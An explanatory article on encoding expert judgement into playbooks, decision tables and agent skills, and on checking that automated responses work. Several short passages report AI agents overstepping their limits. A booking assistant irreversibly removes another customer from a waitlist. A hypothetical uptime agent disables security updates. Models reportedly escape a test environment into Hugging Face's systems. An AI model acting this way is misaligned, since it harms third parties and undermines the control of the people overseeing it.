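# Encoding human judgement into templates for autonomous agents, and verifying that automated responses work as intended

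## From an operator's decision to an automated response

Organisations that face the same kind of decision many times a day often write down how their experienced staff make it, then have software apply the written version. A security team may let a program lock accounts that look stolen, and a benefits office may let one suspend a payment when two income records disagree. The software is quick and works through the night, but it acts without the person whose judgement it follows, and that person may have relied on things nobody wrote down. The work therefore involves both expressing expert judgement in a form software can carry out and checking that the automated responses do what people intended.

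The *operator* is the person whose decisions go into the software, such as a security analyst, network engineer or caseworker. A *template* is a fixed, reusable statement of when to act, what to do, what to leave alone and when to ask a person. A *playbook* is a template for one kind of incident, with ordered steps and branches. A *standard operating procedure* (SOP) serves the same purpose in ordinary language; companies wrote SOPs for their staff and now often give them to AI agents too. The *executor* carries out the template. It may be a workflow engine, a language-model agent or a mixture of the two. A workflow engine runs the same steps in the same way every time, while a *language-model agent* is a program in which a language model chooses and calls tools in a loop to complete a task.

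Official documents use "playbook" in two senses. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), the US standards institute's guide to handling security incidents, describes playbooks as steps for people to perform. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), from the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's signals-intelligence and cyber security agency, uses the word for something that software applies. A security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platform reacts to unusual network activity by running predefined playbooks. These playbooks have to include details that an author could leave out when writing for a colleague, because the platform won't fill them in.

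### A login from a new country

In a small, invented example, an analyst gets an alert that an employee's account has just logged in from a country for the first time. The analyst checks whether the device is also new and whether the company's travel system shows a trip, then either locks the account or closes the alert. An engineer who wants to automate this asks the analyst how they decide, and writes down two rules.

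- Rule 1: if the country is new, the device is new and there is no travel record, lock the account.
- Rule 2: if it is a service account, ask the analyst.

(A service account belongs to a program, such as the nightly backup, rather than to a person.)

The rules record fairly well what the analyst said, but they omit things the analyst weighs without mentioning. On payroll day, the analyst would hesitate to lock the account of the only clerk who can release the salaries. If a colleague had written in chat that morning that the clerk was in Lisbon with a client, the analyst would accept the message as proof of travel, even though the trip wasn't in the travel system. The analyst also has some sense of how disruptive a wrong lock would be. Locking out a summer intern means a phone call, but locking out an engineer who is repairing an outage is much more disruptive.

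A complete template has six parts, and the first draft covers only some of them.

| Part | What it settles | In the first draft |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which event starts the template | A login |
| Conditions | What must hold before the executor acts | New country, new device, no travel record |
| Actions | What the executor does | Lock the account |
| Exceptions | What the executor must leave alone | None, unless rule 2 overrides rule 1 |
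| Escalation | When the executor asks a person | For service accounts |
| Finishing test | How to tell that the response is complete | None |

The blank in the last row is a defect. Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *How to Build an IACD Playbook* (2017), a short guide for security teams, has playbook authors start with the initiating condition, list every possible action in any order, sort the actions into required and optional, and only then put the required ones in sequence. The playbook must finish in a definite end state or start another playbook. The guide's example, rebuilding a server, includes checks that the critical services are running and that the network connection works. The account-lock draft stops once the lock command is sent, and nobody has decided who unlocks the account or how to tell whether an intruder is still inside.

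Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a similar structure for language-model agents in *SoK*, a survey of reusable "skills". They define a skill as a tuple $S = (C, \pi, T, R)$. The applicability condition $C$ returns 1 if the skill fits the agent's observations and current goal, and 0 otherwise. The policy $\pi$ maps observations and the history so far to the next action or to another skill. $T$ is the termination condition, and $R$ is the interface (a name, parameters and return values) through which other programs call the skill. Without $T$, they argue, the calling program cannot determine when to resume. The tuple has no separate element for exceptions or for asking a person. A skill's author can include both in $C$ or $\pi$, but the definition doesn't require either.

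Exceptions are easy to forget because people rarely need to be told them. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant in Australia that altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The user got the booking, but the assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal. Presumably nobody had told the assistant to leave other customers alone, because nobody would think to tell a person that. In its notice on the incident, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) treats this as specification gaming, in which an agent technically achieves an objective in a way that conflicts with the user's intention.

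### Three questions

Things can go wrong at three points between the analyst's judgement and the state of the account, and each needs its own question.

1. Does the template say what the operator meant?
2. Does the executor follow the template?
3. Does the action have the intended effect on the live system?

Any one of these can fail while the other two work. For example, suppose the payroll clerk has flown to Lisbon on a ticket the client booked, so the trip isn't in the travel system, and logs in from a new laptop on payroll day. The executor applies rule 1 correctly and the lock works, so the salaries go out late. The analyst, who had seen the colleague's message, would never have locked the account, so the fault is in the template.

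Suppose the backup program's service account logs in from a new country because an engineer has moved it to another data centre. The analyst wanted to be told about such cases, and rule 2 provides for this. The executor, a language-model agent, finds a new country, a new device and no travel record, and locks the account without asking. The lock command works, so no backup runs that night. The template was right, but the agent did not follow it. A workflow engine can also fail here, for instance if a programmer has connected the "service account" check to the wrong field, but it will then fail in the same way every time.

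In the third case, a thief has logged in to the company's mail system with the password of an employee who is at home asleep. The executor locks the account under Rule 1, as the analyst would have done, and the directory correctly reports that the lock succeeded. But the lock only stops new logins, and the mail system keeps existing sessions open, so the thief goes on reading mail until the session expires.

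Two terms from software engineering partly match these questions. *Validation* is checking that the template matches what the operator and the organisation want, which is the first question. *Verification* is checking that a template or an executor has its stated properties. It covers the second question, as well as checks on the template alone, such as whether two of its rules ever require contradictory actions. Answering the third question requires stating the intended effect and then checking the live system after the action. The execution log is not enough, though people tend to use it because it is available. In the payroll and open mail session cases, it would show every step completed without error.

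### Where templates run, and what runs them

Playbooks are most explicit in security response. The Australian Signals Directorate lists quarantining a system, blocking network traffic and revoking credentials as typical automated actions. It also warns that a badly configured platform may mistake ordinary user behaviour for an incident and isolate those users, disrupting services. In *Cyber Autonomy*, a chapter on automated cyber defence, Ko (2020) explains that such disruption matters more for some systems than for others, because software behind critical infrastructure, emergency services or round-the-clock manufacturing has complex dependencies and its owners cannot switch it off at will.

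Cloud operations teams use similar templates to restart failed servers, add capacity or undo a faulty release. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that is told to maximise uptime and disables security updates because they force reboots. In customer service, a template might let an executor refund small sums and pass large ones to a supervisor. Benefits offices handle many similar cases, and Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI* reports that Australia's official standard describes such high-volume administration as a particularly promising use for agents. But someone whose payment is wrongly suspended may not be able to wait for the correction.

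Traders have long used a very small template, the stop-loss order, which sells a holding once its price falls to a set level. It also illustrates the third question. In a fast-falling market, the order triggers exactly as written but may still sell far below the level the trader had in mind.

The systems that carry out templates have changed more than the templates themselves. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers built expert systems by interviewing specialists and writing their knowledge down as if-then rules, which a general-purpose program then applied to each case. One such system, MYCIN, built at Stanford, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. Because it only gave advice, a poor rule could have done harm only if a physician had accepted the advice and acted on it.

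Workflow engines removed that person from the routine cases. Ko traces the security branch of this history to the late 1990s, when security information and event management (SIEM) tools began to gather logs from across an organisation and could already block traffic from malicious addresses. Another stage in his scheme is the pre-programmed workflow of the form "if this is true, then do x; otherwise, do y", and he dates the vendors' push towards "security automation" to 2017. He describes playbooks unflatteringly as hardcoded heuristics that script responses to triggers. But a large advantage of hardcoding is that once an engineer has tested a branch, the engine will run it the same way next time, provided that the inputs and connected systems stay the same.

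Language-model agents give up some of that. They can read an SOP written for people and handle a chat message about Lisbon that no rule anticipated, but they may also skip a step. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that an agent may act differently on prompts that appear identical, because of randomness in the model or differences in context. Most of the difficulty with a workflow engine lies in the first and third questions, but with an agent the second is also unresolved.

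### What official guidance keeps for people

Government agencies have published a lot of advice on this since 2025, and it is fairly consistent about which decisions should stay with people.

One decision is what to automate at all. The Australian Signals Directorate says security professionals should choose which parts of a response a SOAR platform automates, engineers should design the automation, and lawyers or compliance staff should assess its risks. It adds that automated actions do not replace human responders, and that SOAR platforms usually don't suit organisations without an experienced security team. On 1 May, CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, released *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with its Australian, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts and the US National Security Agency. The agencies say that system designers or operators, not the agent, must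 decide when an action needs human approval. They also want organisations to confine agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks for now, and to consider whether they could abolish a repetitive process instead of automating it.

NIST notes that an organisation's leadership may hold the authority to shut down or rebuild critical services. For agents, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend prior human approval of any high-impact action, such as resetting a system, opening an outbound network connection or deleting critical records. In uncertain situations, the agent should stop and escalate. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the call for approval points on 24 July, after OpenAI's models had left their test environment during an evaluation and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers. It asked that people be able to review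 AI-driven actions and reverse them where necessary. In the same notice, it also describes agents as a potentially powerful aid to cyber defenders.

People should also be able to intervene, and someone must be accountable for the result. NIST suggests that organisations consider automating some containment, such as quarantining malware or moving a compromised computer to an isolated network, but recommends that incident handlers still be able to choose containment actions manually, instead of or in addition to the automated ones. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2026) wants authorised government staff to be able to monitor an agent in real time, adjust what it does, and pause or stop it. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary NIST draft by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), would have organisations name a human owner for the actions of AI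 systems and define who approves AI-assisted defence, according to a summary by the lawyers Farmer and Abutouq.

The older playbook guide from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory describes two ways to include a person in the sequence. Either the software generates possible actions and a person authorises them, or a person selects the actions and the software executes them. The guide presents both as steps towards full automation. The 2026 guidance also allows autonomy to increase in stages, but still requires prior approval for high-impact actions.

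All of this is advice, and the agencies offer no measurements of how often a human approver catches a bad action. They also leave each organisation to decide what counts as high impact, which is hard. The Australian list of ordinary automated responses includes revoking credentials, and locking an account is similar. A lock is easy to undo, so it scores well on reversibility, one of the three criteria that the Australian Signals Directorate recommends for classifying an agent's actions, along with impact and likelihood. But the same command that inconveniences an intern stops salaries from being paid if it locks out the payroll clerk on the day they are processed. An organisation that sorts actions by type will let the agent apply both locks without approval. To distinguish between them, it needs the knowledge that the analyst never mentioned.

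## Finding out how an expert decides

People who have done a task for years stop noticing many of its steps and find it hard to report them, which is how a careful analyst could leave the payroll clerk out of the rules. *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (Sullivan, Ortega et al., 2008) describes this as a change from declarative knowledge, the facts a person can state, to procedural knowledge, knowing how to do something. Procedural knowledge works quickly and largely outside awareness, so an expert who relies on it can do the job well but describe it badly.

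An expert may also decide without following a rule, and may then have to make one up when an engineer asks for it. *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988), a report for the US Army, describes how fire commanders and other experts decide under time pressure. In its model, a commander recognises a familiar kind of fire, and an action comes to mind with that recognition. If there is time, the commander imagines how the action would go, then accepts it, adjusts it or turns to another, without comparing options side by side.

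### How much experts leave out

Sullivan and colleagues filmed three colorectal surgeons, all recognised in their department as outstanding teachers, as each taught a colonoscopy to junior doctors. They told the surgeons to think aloud and to describe the steps and decisions as fully as possible. The lead researcher then reviewed the films, questioned the surgeons about their decisions, and drew up a checklist of 26 essential steps and a list of decision points, such as judging how hard to push the scope without causing harm. While teaching, the surgeons mentioned 61%, 46% and 50% of the steps, but explained how to perform only 50%, 30% and 26%. They mentioned 43%, 25% and 38% of the decision points.

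These figures are rough. The researchers found no accepted standard, so they built the lists from interviews with the same three surgeons. They also report 14 decision points in some parts of their article and 16 in others. A surgeon may also have skipped a decision because that day's patient didn't call for it.

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) had a better standard for measuring what experts leave out. The researchers filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the neck, and recruited three other surgeons to help establish the full list of 46 steps. On average, the teachers omitted 51% of the action steps and 73% of the decision steps, of which there were only five. When the researchers interviewed them afterwards, the experts described 44% of all the steps unprompted and only 66%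 even with skilled questioning.

Asking more experts does not necessarily produce a more complete description. *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* reports a study in which ten trauma surgeons described how to perform an emergency shunt. Four worked from memory, five had visual aids and surgical instruments, and one, chosen at random, went through a structured interview. The surgeons who worked from memory omitted nearly 70% of the necessary decision steps. The structured interview produced a more accurate and complete description than the unaided accounts of several surgeons, though a single interview is limited evidence.

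All three studies concern surgery, where much of the skill is manual, so a security analyst might leave out less when describing their work. But in the cricothyrotomy study, experts reported their actions better than their decisions. That pattern would be a problem for anyone writing a template, because its conditions and exceptions come from the expert's decisions.

### Asking about one incident at a time

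In Klein and MacGregor's critical decision method, the interviewer asks about a particular incident that the expert handled, rather than asking for rules. The method grew out of studies of fire commanders, and Klein and MacGregor have since used it with paramedics, tank platoon leaders and design engineers, among others.

The interviewer first helps the expert choose an incident, usually from the past three months, in which experience mattered and a less experienced person might have failed. Incidents in which the expert made a mistake are also useful. The expert tells the whole story with few interruptions, so that the interviewer comes across as a listener rather than an interrogator. Together they then build a timeline of what the expert saw and did, often with a map. Next, the interviewer goes back over the timeline and asks about each point where the expert's understanding of the situation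 changed or where someone could have acted differently.

Suppose the analyst from the login example picks a morning when they left a suspicious account open. The timeline shows the alert at 8:52, checks of the device at 8:54 and the travel system at 8:55, and a search of the team chat at 8:57. No written rule mentions the chat. The interviewer asks why the analyst looked there, and the analyst says that it was payroll day and nobody but the account's owner could release the salaries. The analyst had never thought of this when asked for their rules, but recalls it easily when describing what happened that morning.

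Klein and MacGregor sort their questions into types. For some of these types, the table lists both what the two learned from firefighters and a question for the analyst.

| Type of question | What firefighters reported | A question for the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Cues | The colour of the smoke, as a sign of how hot the fire was | What made you look twice at this login? |
| Causal factors | How the roof was built, which affected whether a crew could stand on it | What could have made a lock go badly? |
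| Changes of goal | The fire was too advanced to put out, so the aim became evacuation | When did you stop trying to confirm a theft? |
| Similar cases | A billboard that once fell into the street, so the commander moved the crowd back | Which earlier case did this remind you of? |
| Options | Whether to use a harness, a strap or a ladder belt for a rescue | What else could you have done at 8:57? |
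| Hypotheticals | What would have followed if the crew had not acted | What if you had locked the account at once? |

They also ask what information the expert wished they had, and how a novice might have gone wrong. The novice question seems especially useful for templates, because an executor that knows only the written rules is much like a novice. The interviewer compiles the answers into an inventory of critical cues and an analysis of each decision point, which an engineer can turn into conditions and exceptions.

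Choosing an expert is difficult. Klein and MacGregor warn that rank and years of service don't always reflect skill, that the best people may be too busy, and that some very able experts dislike talking about their work. They suggest looking for the person who notices causes that colleagues miss.

The method also depends on memory. Klein and MacGregor found that people seemed to remember critical incidents well even after a year, but an expert may have retold a vivid incident so often that the story has become tidier than the event. They also acknowledge that their analysis of decision points relied largely on inference. Finally, the method focuses on unusual incidents, whereas a template mostly handles ordinary ones. *Designing for implementation*, a study of screening for partner violence in trauma care in Alberta, Canada, addressed this by using the critical decision method only for critical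 or atypical cases. For routine cases, it used a different interview, which breaks a task into parts and identifies the knowledge each part needs.

### From interviews to a checked description

Cognitive task analysis covers methods that record the thinking behind a task as well as its visible steps. One of the most popular in health research is the critical decision method. In the systematic review *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research*, 36 studies used this method, 30 used other cognitive task analysis interviews, and one used both. Only four relied on think-aloud exercises, in which experts talk through their work as they do it.

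A full analysis usually begins with documents and observation, so that the interviewer knows the vocabulary and can spot gaps. The analyst then chooses a format for the results (a checklist, a flow chart, a table of decisions and cues), fills it in through interviews, has experts check the draft, and puts it into the form its users need. *Stepwise development of a simulation environment for operating room teams* used this process for vertebroplasty, a minimally invasive operation on the spine. The researchers read documents, watched ten operations in five German operating theatres, interviewed five surgeons, four nurses and four anaesthetists, and convened an expert panel. They divided the operation into six main steps, with 21 smaller steps for the surgeons, 20 for the nurses and 22 for the anaesthetists.

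That study is a reminder that the operator may not have all the relevant knowledge. A nurse's account of an operation includes details that a surgeon's doesn't, and someone in payroll knows which day a locked account would do the most damage.

Researchers differ a little on how many experts are enough. Sullivan and colleagues cite work in other fields suggesting two to five, while *Insights on Public Health Professionals Non-technical Skills in an Emergency Response* says that interviews usually reach saturation, the point after which they add little new, at five or six. But saturation only means that the answers have begun to repeat. If every analyst on a team checks the chat without thinking about it, six interviews may pass without anyone mentioning it. Experts can also disagree, and someone then has to decide whose judgement the template should follow.

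The larger obstacle is time. Sullivan and colleagues report that a trained analyst needs about 30 to 35 hours to capture one hour of focused expertise, and they estimate that their own analysis took about 30 hours. At that rate, a security team with 50 playbooks, each based on an hour of expertise, would need 1,500 to 1,750 hours.

### Inferring the policy from judgements

Another approach doesn't ask experts to explain anything. In policy capturing, a researcher shows the expert many cases, each described by the same few cues, and records a judgement on each. The researcher then fits an equation to the judgements:

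$$y = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_nx_n$$

Here $y$ is the judgement, each $x$ is a cue, and each $b$ is the weight the cue appears to carry. The fitted weights are the captured policy.

In a small invented example, every login comes from a new country. Let $x_1$ be 1 if the device is new and 0 otherwise, and let $x_2$ be 1 if there is no travel record and 0 otherwise. The analyst sees each kind of login twice, some days apart, and each time rates from 0 to 100 how strongly they favour locking the account.

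| New device ($x_1$) | No travel record ($x_2$) | First rating | Second rating | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 30 | 35 |
| 0 | 1 | 50 | 40 | 45 |
| 1 | 1 | 55 | 75 | 65 |

The best-fitting equation is $y = 15 + 20x_1 + 30x_2$. A missing travel record raises this analyst's score more than a new device does, which the analyst might not have been able to say. If the company locks accounts at 60 or above, the analyst would lock the account after the last kind of login on one day but not on another. The equation gives that login 65 every time, so the account would always be locked.

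An executor can apply such an equation directly, but the equation can only give weight to cues that the researcher included in the case descriptions. When two cues nearly always occur together, the researcher can't tell from the data which one the expert is using. A plain weighted sum also can't represent a cue that matters only in combination with another, unless the researcher adds a term for the combination. For example, a new device might be alarming only when there is no travel record.

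### Why the equation can beat the expert

A model of an expert's judgements can be slightly more accurate than the expert. In *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), the American psychologist Lewis Goldberg used judgements from 29 clinicians who had tried to tell, from the personality-test scores of 861 patients, which were psychotic and which neurotic. He fitted an equation to each clinician's judgements, without using the actual diagnoses. On average, the clinicians' judgements correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the equations' predictions correlated 0.31.

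They did better because they were consistent. A standard result in the study of judgement, the lens model equation, makes this precise:

$$r_a = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

- $r_a$ is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the judgements and the truth.
- $R_e$ is how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the truth.
- $R_s$ is how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the judge.
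- $G$ is the correlation between the predictions of those two weighted sums.
- $C$ is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It is above zero when the judge knows something true that the weighted sum misses.

The accuracy of the judge's equation is $G R_e$. Suppose that $G$ is 0.9, $R_e$ is 0.7 and $R_s$ is 0.8. If $C$ is zero, the judge's accuracy is 0.50 and the equation's is 0.63, because the judge's departures from the equation are only noise. If $C$ is 0.3, the judge gains about 0.13 and matches the equation. So the equation is more accurate than the judge unless the judge's departures from it contain enough real knowledge.

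Later work broadly supports Goldberg. In their meta-analysis *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) found that models of judges were more accurate than the judges. They found no clear evidence that the models' advantage depended on the field or on whether the judge was an expert or a novice.

The clinicians' equations got most of their accuracy from using sensible cues in the right direction and adding them up the same way every time, so their success doesn't show that they captured the clinicians' judgement. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes reanalysed Goldberg's data with weights chosen at random, fixing only whether each cue should count for or against. These averaged 0.30, almost as good as the models of the clinicians, and equal weights reached 0.34, so the exact weights mattered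 little, at least in this task. An equation fitted to the actual diagnoses reached 0.46. Where an organisation has reliable records of how past cases turned out, it may do better to fit its equation to those than to the expert's decisions.

Paul Meehl had raised the main objection in 1954, in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, although he advocated formulas. In his example, an equation predicts quite accurately whether a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who learned that the professor had just broken a leg would drop the prediction, but the equation has no term for broken legs because they are too rare to have appeared in the data.

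The payroll clerk is a broken-leg case, a rare exception that the equation misses. If the analyst rates 200 logins and only one is the clerk's on payroll day, that one low rating hardly changes the equation. Even if the researcher adds a cue for it, they can't tell from one case whether the rating reflects a firm policy or a moment's inconsistency. The critical decision method is much better suited to finding such cases because the interviewer looks for them. It therefore seems sensible to use an equation for most cases and interviews for the exceptions, as long as the exceptions are few and specific. An executor or supervisor who can make an exception whenever a case feels unusual will bring back the inconsistency that the equation removed.

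### Learning from records

Interviews and rating exercises take up experts' time, but many organisations already have years of records of what those experts did. In process mining, analysts try to reconstruct a procedure from these records. They need an event log in which each entry has a case number, an activity and a time. If "check device" often comes directly before "lock account" and the reverse never happens, a simple algorithm draws an arrow from the first to the second. If two checks occur in either order, it treats them as independent. Where the path divides, another program can search the recorded data for a condition that separates the cases by the branch they took.

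This reveals steps that people take but don't mention, and it covers ordinary cases as well as memorable ones. But a log records actions without the reasons for them. In the analyst's log, the payroll-day case reads "check device, check travel record, close alert". The message about Lisbon was in the chat, which the security system doesn't record, so the case looks like a mistake or a random exception. A log also records bad habits in the same way as good judgement. If analysts close doubtful alerts quickly at the end of a shift, an algorithm may well produce a rule based on the time of day.

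*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a version of this approach at a major cloud provider, where AI agents diagnose and repair network faults. The agents' playbooks come from a five-step process.

1. Observation: the system watches engineers resolve incidents and captures their commands, decisions and checks.
2. Extraction: it looks for patterns across many incidents of a similar type.
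3. Formalisation: the patterns become playbooks with explicit preconditions, steps, decision points and tests of success.
4. Verification: the playbooks have to produce correct outcomes on historical data.
5. Refinement: results from the agents' work and feedback from people lead to updates.

Malik's formalised playbooks have some of the parts that the account-lock draft lacked, notably a test of success. But observation can capture a decision only if it leaves a trace, and an engineer who considers restarting a router and decides against it may leave none. Extraction tends to keep what recurs, so a consideration that mattered once in 500 incidents is likely to be lost. Checking against historical data may not recover it, because the history may contain few such cases or none.

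According to Malik, the system resolves over 90% of well-understood types of incidents without human help, and acts unnecessarily in less than 5% of cases. These are the provider's own figures for the whole system, including its safety checks and automatic rollbacks. Malik reports no separate test of how faithfully the playbooks capture what the engineers knew.

Existing playbooks are another kind of record. *IC-SECURE* (Kremer, Wudali and colleagues, 2023) trained a neural network on security alerts and their playbooks. As an analyst writes a new playbook, the system uses the alert, the unfinished playbook and the current step to suggest the next security tool, and the analyst chooses. On three datasets, its top suggestion was correct more than 80% of the time, and the correct tool was among its top three more than 92% of the time. A suggestion counted as correct if it matched the existing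 playbook, so a perfect score would mean repeating any omissions in that playbook.

Language models make it easier to extract procedures from ordinary text, such as manuals, incident reports and interview transcripts. Grohs, Abb and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Accomplish Business Process Management Tasks*, had GPT-4 turn written descriptions of business processes into formal process models. It did about as well as specialised tools, or better, without much tuning. Agents can also turn their own successful runs into reusable workflows, but these record what worked for the agent, not how an expert would have decided. Written sources can have the same problem as the surgeons' accounts. A model can organise what an expert wrote, but if the expert left out most of the decisions, it must either leave them out too or guess. A plausible guess may be worse than an omission, because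 the engineer has no reason to question it.

A language model could also conduct the interview. The critical decision method's questions are standard enough for a model to ask, and much of the 30 hours of work goes into transcribing and coding, which models do cheaply. The main uncertainty is whether the model would notice the search of the chat at 8:57 and ask about it. The method used in the cricothyrotomy study could test this. Separate experts would establish the full list of steps, and researchers would then count how many an expert describes unprompted and how many more a human interviewer and a model each bring out.

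## The forms a template can take

Once the interviews have taught the engineer about payroll day, the search of the team chat and the sessions that stay open after a lock, someone has to write this down for an executor. The template can be a table of decisions, a graph of steps, instructions in ordinary language, or a list of costs from which a program works out the response. The form affects who can spot a mistake and what happens in a case nobody foresaw.

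One such case is a technician who logs in from abroad, on a borrowed laptop and with no travel record, to repair an outage. The analyst would leave the account open until the repair was done. But nobody thought to mention outages, so none of the versions below covers them.

### A decision table

A decision table gives an action for each combination of conditions. In this one, every login comes from a new country.

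| Service account? | New device? | Travel record? | Only person who can release salaries today? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Any | Any | Any | Ask the analyst |
| No | No | Any | Any | Close the alert |
| No | Yes | Yes | Any | Close the alert |
| No | Yes | No | Yes | Ask the analyst |
| No | Yes | No | No | Lock the account |

The engineer's first draft left it unclear whether the rule for service accounts overrode the rule for locking, and the table settles this. Four yes-or-no conditions make $2^4 = 16$ cases, and the five rows cover each case exactly once (eight, four, two, one and one). A program can do the same count to find gaps and contradictions. But each new condition doubles the number of cases, so ten conditions make 1,024.

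Someone in payroll who has never programmed could read the fourth row and point out that two clerks can now release the salaries. That person could not tell from the table how the executor finds the answers, or whether a laptop with a newly installed operating system counts as a new device. The table also has no place for an instruction to close open sessions after a lock. The engineer could add a column for chat messages about a trip, but something would have to read the messages and turn them into a yes or a no.

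The technician has a personal account, a new device, no travel record and nothing to do with salaries, so the executor applies the last row and locks the account. The table is complete only for the conditions someone thought to include.

### A playbook as a graph

Collaborative Automated Course of Action Operations (CACAO) is an open standard for security playbooks from the standards body OASIS. *Operationalizing Cybersecurity Knowledge* (Tsirakis, Fysarakis and colleagues, 2025) explains that playbooks before CACAO relied on proprietary technology, which made them hard to exchange. A CACAO playbook is a file in JSON, a text format for structured data, and its steps form a graph. *Reviewing BPMN as a Modeling Notation for CACAO Security Playbooks* (Zych, Mavroeidis and colleagues, 2023) describes the step types in version 2.0. The last column applies them to the account lock.

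| Step type | What the executor does | In the account-lock playbook |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Enters the playbook | Begin with the login alert |
| Action | Has a person or device carry out commands on a target | Lock the account in the company directory |
| If condition | Takes one branch if true, another if false | Is this a service account? |
| Switch condition | Takes one of several branches | Is the user an intern, a clerk or an administrator? |
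| Parallel | Runs several branches at once | Look up the device and the travel record |
| While condition | Repeats a branch while something is true | Close mail sessions while any remain open |
| Playbook action | Runs another playbook | Run the stolen-password playbook |
| End | Finishes a branch or the playbook | Stop when no session remains |

The graph specifies the order of the steps, who or what performs each one, and when the work is finished. CACAO 2.0 doesn't define events that start a playbook, so the security team has to set up elsewhere which alert runs it. A program can check that the file follows the standard's format, and an optional digital signature identifies who signed it.

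The analyst would struggle to correct the file directly. Even a simple playbook is hundreds of lines long, and CACAO provides no way to draw one. Zych and colleagues therefore tried drawing playbooks in Business Process Model and Notation (BPMN), a flowchart standard that many security teams already use. Some steps are easy to convert. For example, an action step becomes a BPMN task, and a playbook action becomes a call to another process.

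Branches are harder to convert. In CACAO, each branch finishes with its own End step, and the executor then returns to the condition to find the next step. In BPMN, the executor follows the chosen path to the end of the process. Suppose the engineer writes a branch that asks the analyst about service accounts and then ends, and makes the lock the next step after the condition. Someone used to BPMN would expect the process to stop after asking the analyst about a service account, but a CACAO executor would return to the condition and then lock the account. Zych and colleagues suggest ways to draw the return explicitly, such as enclosing the branches in a sub-process. They conclude that the two standards correspond at an abstract level, but that conversion is complicated because the same CACAO step can be drawn in several ways in BPMN. An analyst who approves a diagram should therefore also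 see how the actual file behaves on a few cases.

The result for the technician is no better than with the table, because the executor follows whichever branch has conditions that match the data. Tsirakis and colleagues also warn that a shared playbook may be out of date, and the people who wrote it can't have known who releases the salaries at another company.

### What practitioners leave out

A more detailed format doesn't supply details the writer never thought of. In *How Ready is Your Ready?* (2022), Stevens, Votipka and colleagues asked twelve practitioners at two organisations to write two playbooks each, one for password guessing and one for the misuse of valid credentials. The practitioners wrote one playbook with the IACD method, which produces a flowchart, and the other with an older NIST guide, which usually leads to detailed text. The researchers randomised which method went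 with which incident. Three outside experts then assessed the 24 playbooks.

The practitioners took 33 minutes on average with IACD and 42 with NIST. Ten of them named the flowchart as the most useful feature of IACD, and some liked how the NIST guide prompted them for detail, such as what an alert email should contain. The experts nevertheless judged that 11 of the 24 playbooks were not detailed enough for real use, and the practitioners' experience made no meaningful difference to accuracy.

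Seven playbooks lacked necessary steps that their authors had apparently taken for granted. One, for logins to a decoy account, left out checking whether an administrator had logged in to stop the account from expiring. Most playbooks omitted some of the people to notify. Four relied too heavily on automation, and several would have disabled accounts automatically during a password-guessing attack, which could lock out the administrators who were trying to stop it. The people who wrote these playbooks knew their own networks, but they still made much the same mistake as locking out the payroll clerk.

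One of the organisations then adopted two of the highest-rated playbooks, and the researchers staged three attacks without warning the staff. In the first, two experienced employees traced the attack within an hour, but largely credited their experience rather than the playbook. A junior technician overlooked the alert at least 19 times, took 14 days to notice the attack, and missed the second one altogether.

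The staff then added exact commands, click-by-click instructions and lists of people to notify, and senior colleagues began to help the juniors more. In the third exercise, that technician and a new employee resolved the incident in 90 and 104 minutes. Too few people took part, and too much changed at once, for the exercises to show how much the added detail helped.

Stevens and colleagues also recommend stating the purpose of every task, partly to help engineers who later automate it.

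### Instructions in ordinary language

Purposes are easiest to state in ordinary language. An SOP for an agent can be just text, but many developers now package one as an *agent skill*, a folder with an instruction file called SKILL.md and, if needed, scripts and reference documents. *SkillJuror* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agent chooses a skill by its short description, then reads the instruction file and opens the other files as needed. The instruction file for the account lock might read as follows.

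> **Name:** suspicious-login
>
> **Description:** Use when an alert reports a login from a country new to the account.
>
> Never lock a service account; ask the analyst. For other accounts, check the device and the travel system. If the device is new and there is no travel record, search the team chat for a colleague's message explaining the trip. Before locking an account, consider what the lock would stop today. On payroll day, for example, locking out the only clerk who can release the salaries would leave everyone unpaid. If a lock could do that kind of damage, ask the analyst. After a lock, run the script that closes open sessions and confirm that none remain.

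The analyst can read and correct this text without an engineer. It includes the chat and gives a reason for the payroll exception. That reason might help the technician, because an agent could infer that interrupting an outage repair does similar damage. But the agent might not make that inference, or might decide differently the next time. It has to judge what counts as "that kind of damage" and whether a colleague's message is convincing. A program can test the script but can't count the cases the text covers, so the engineer has to try the agent on examples.

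### Whether skills help agents

Skills written by people usually help. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 87 tasks, each with and without such skills. Across 18 combinations of a model and the software that connects it to its tools, skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. On the seven cybersecurity tasks, the average rose from 29.5% to 48.4%.

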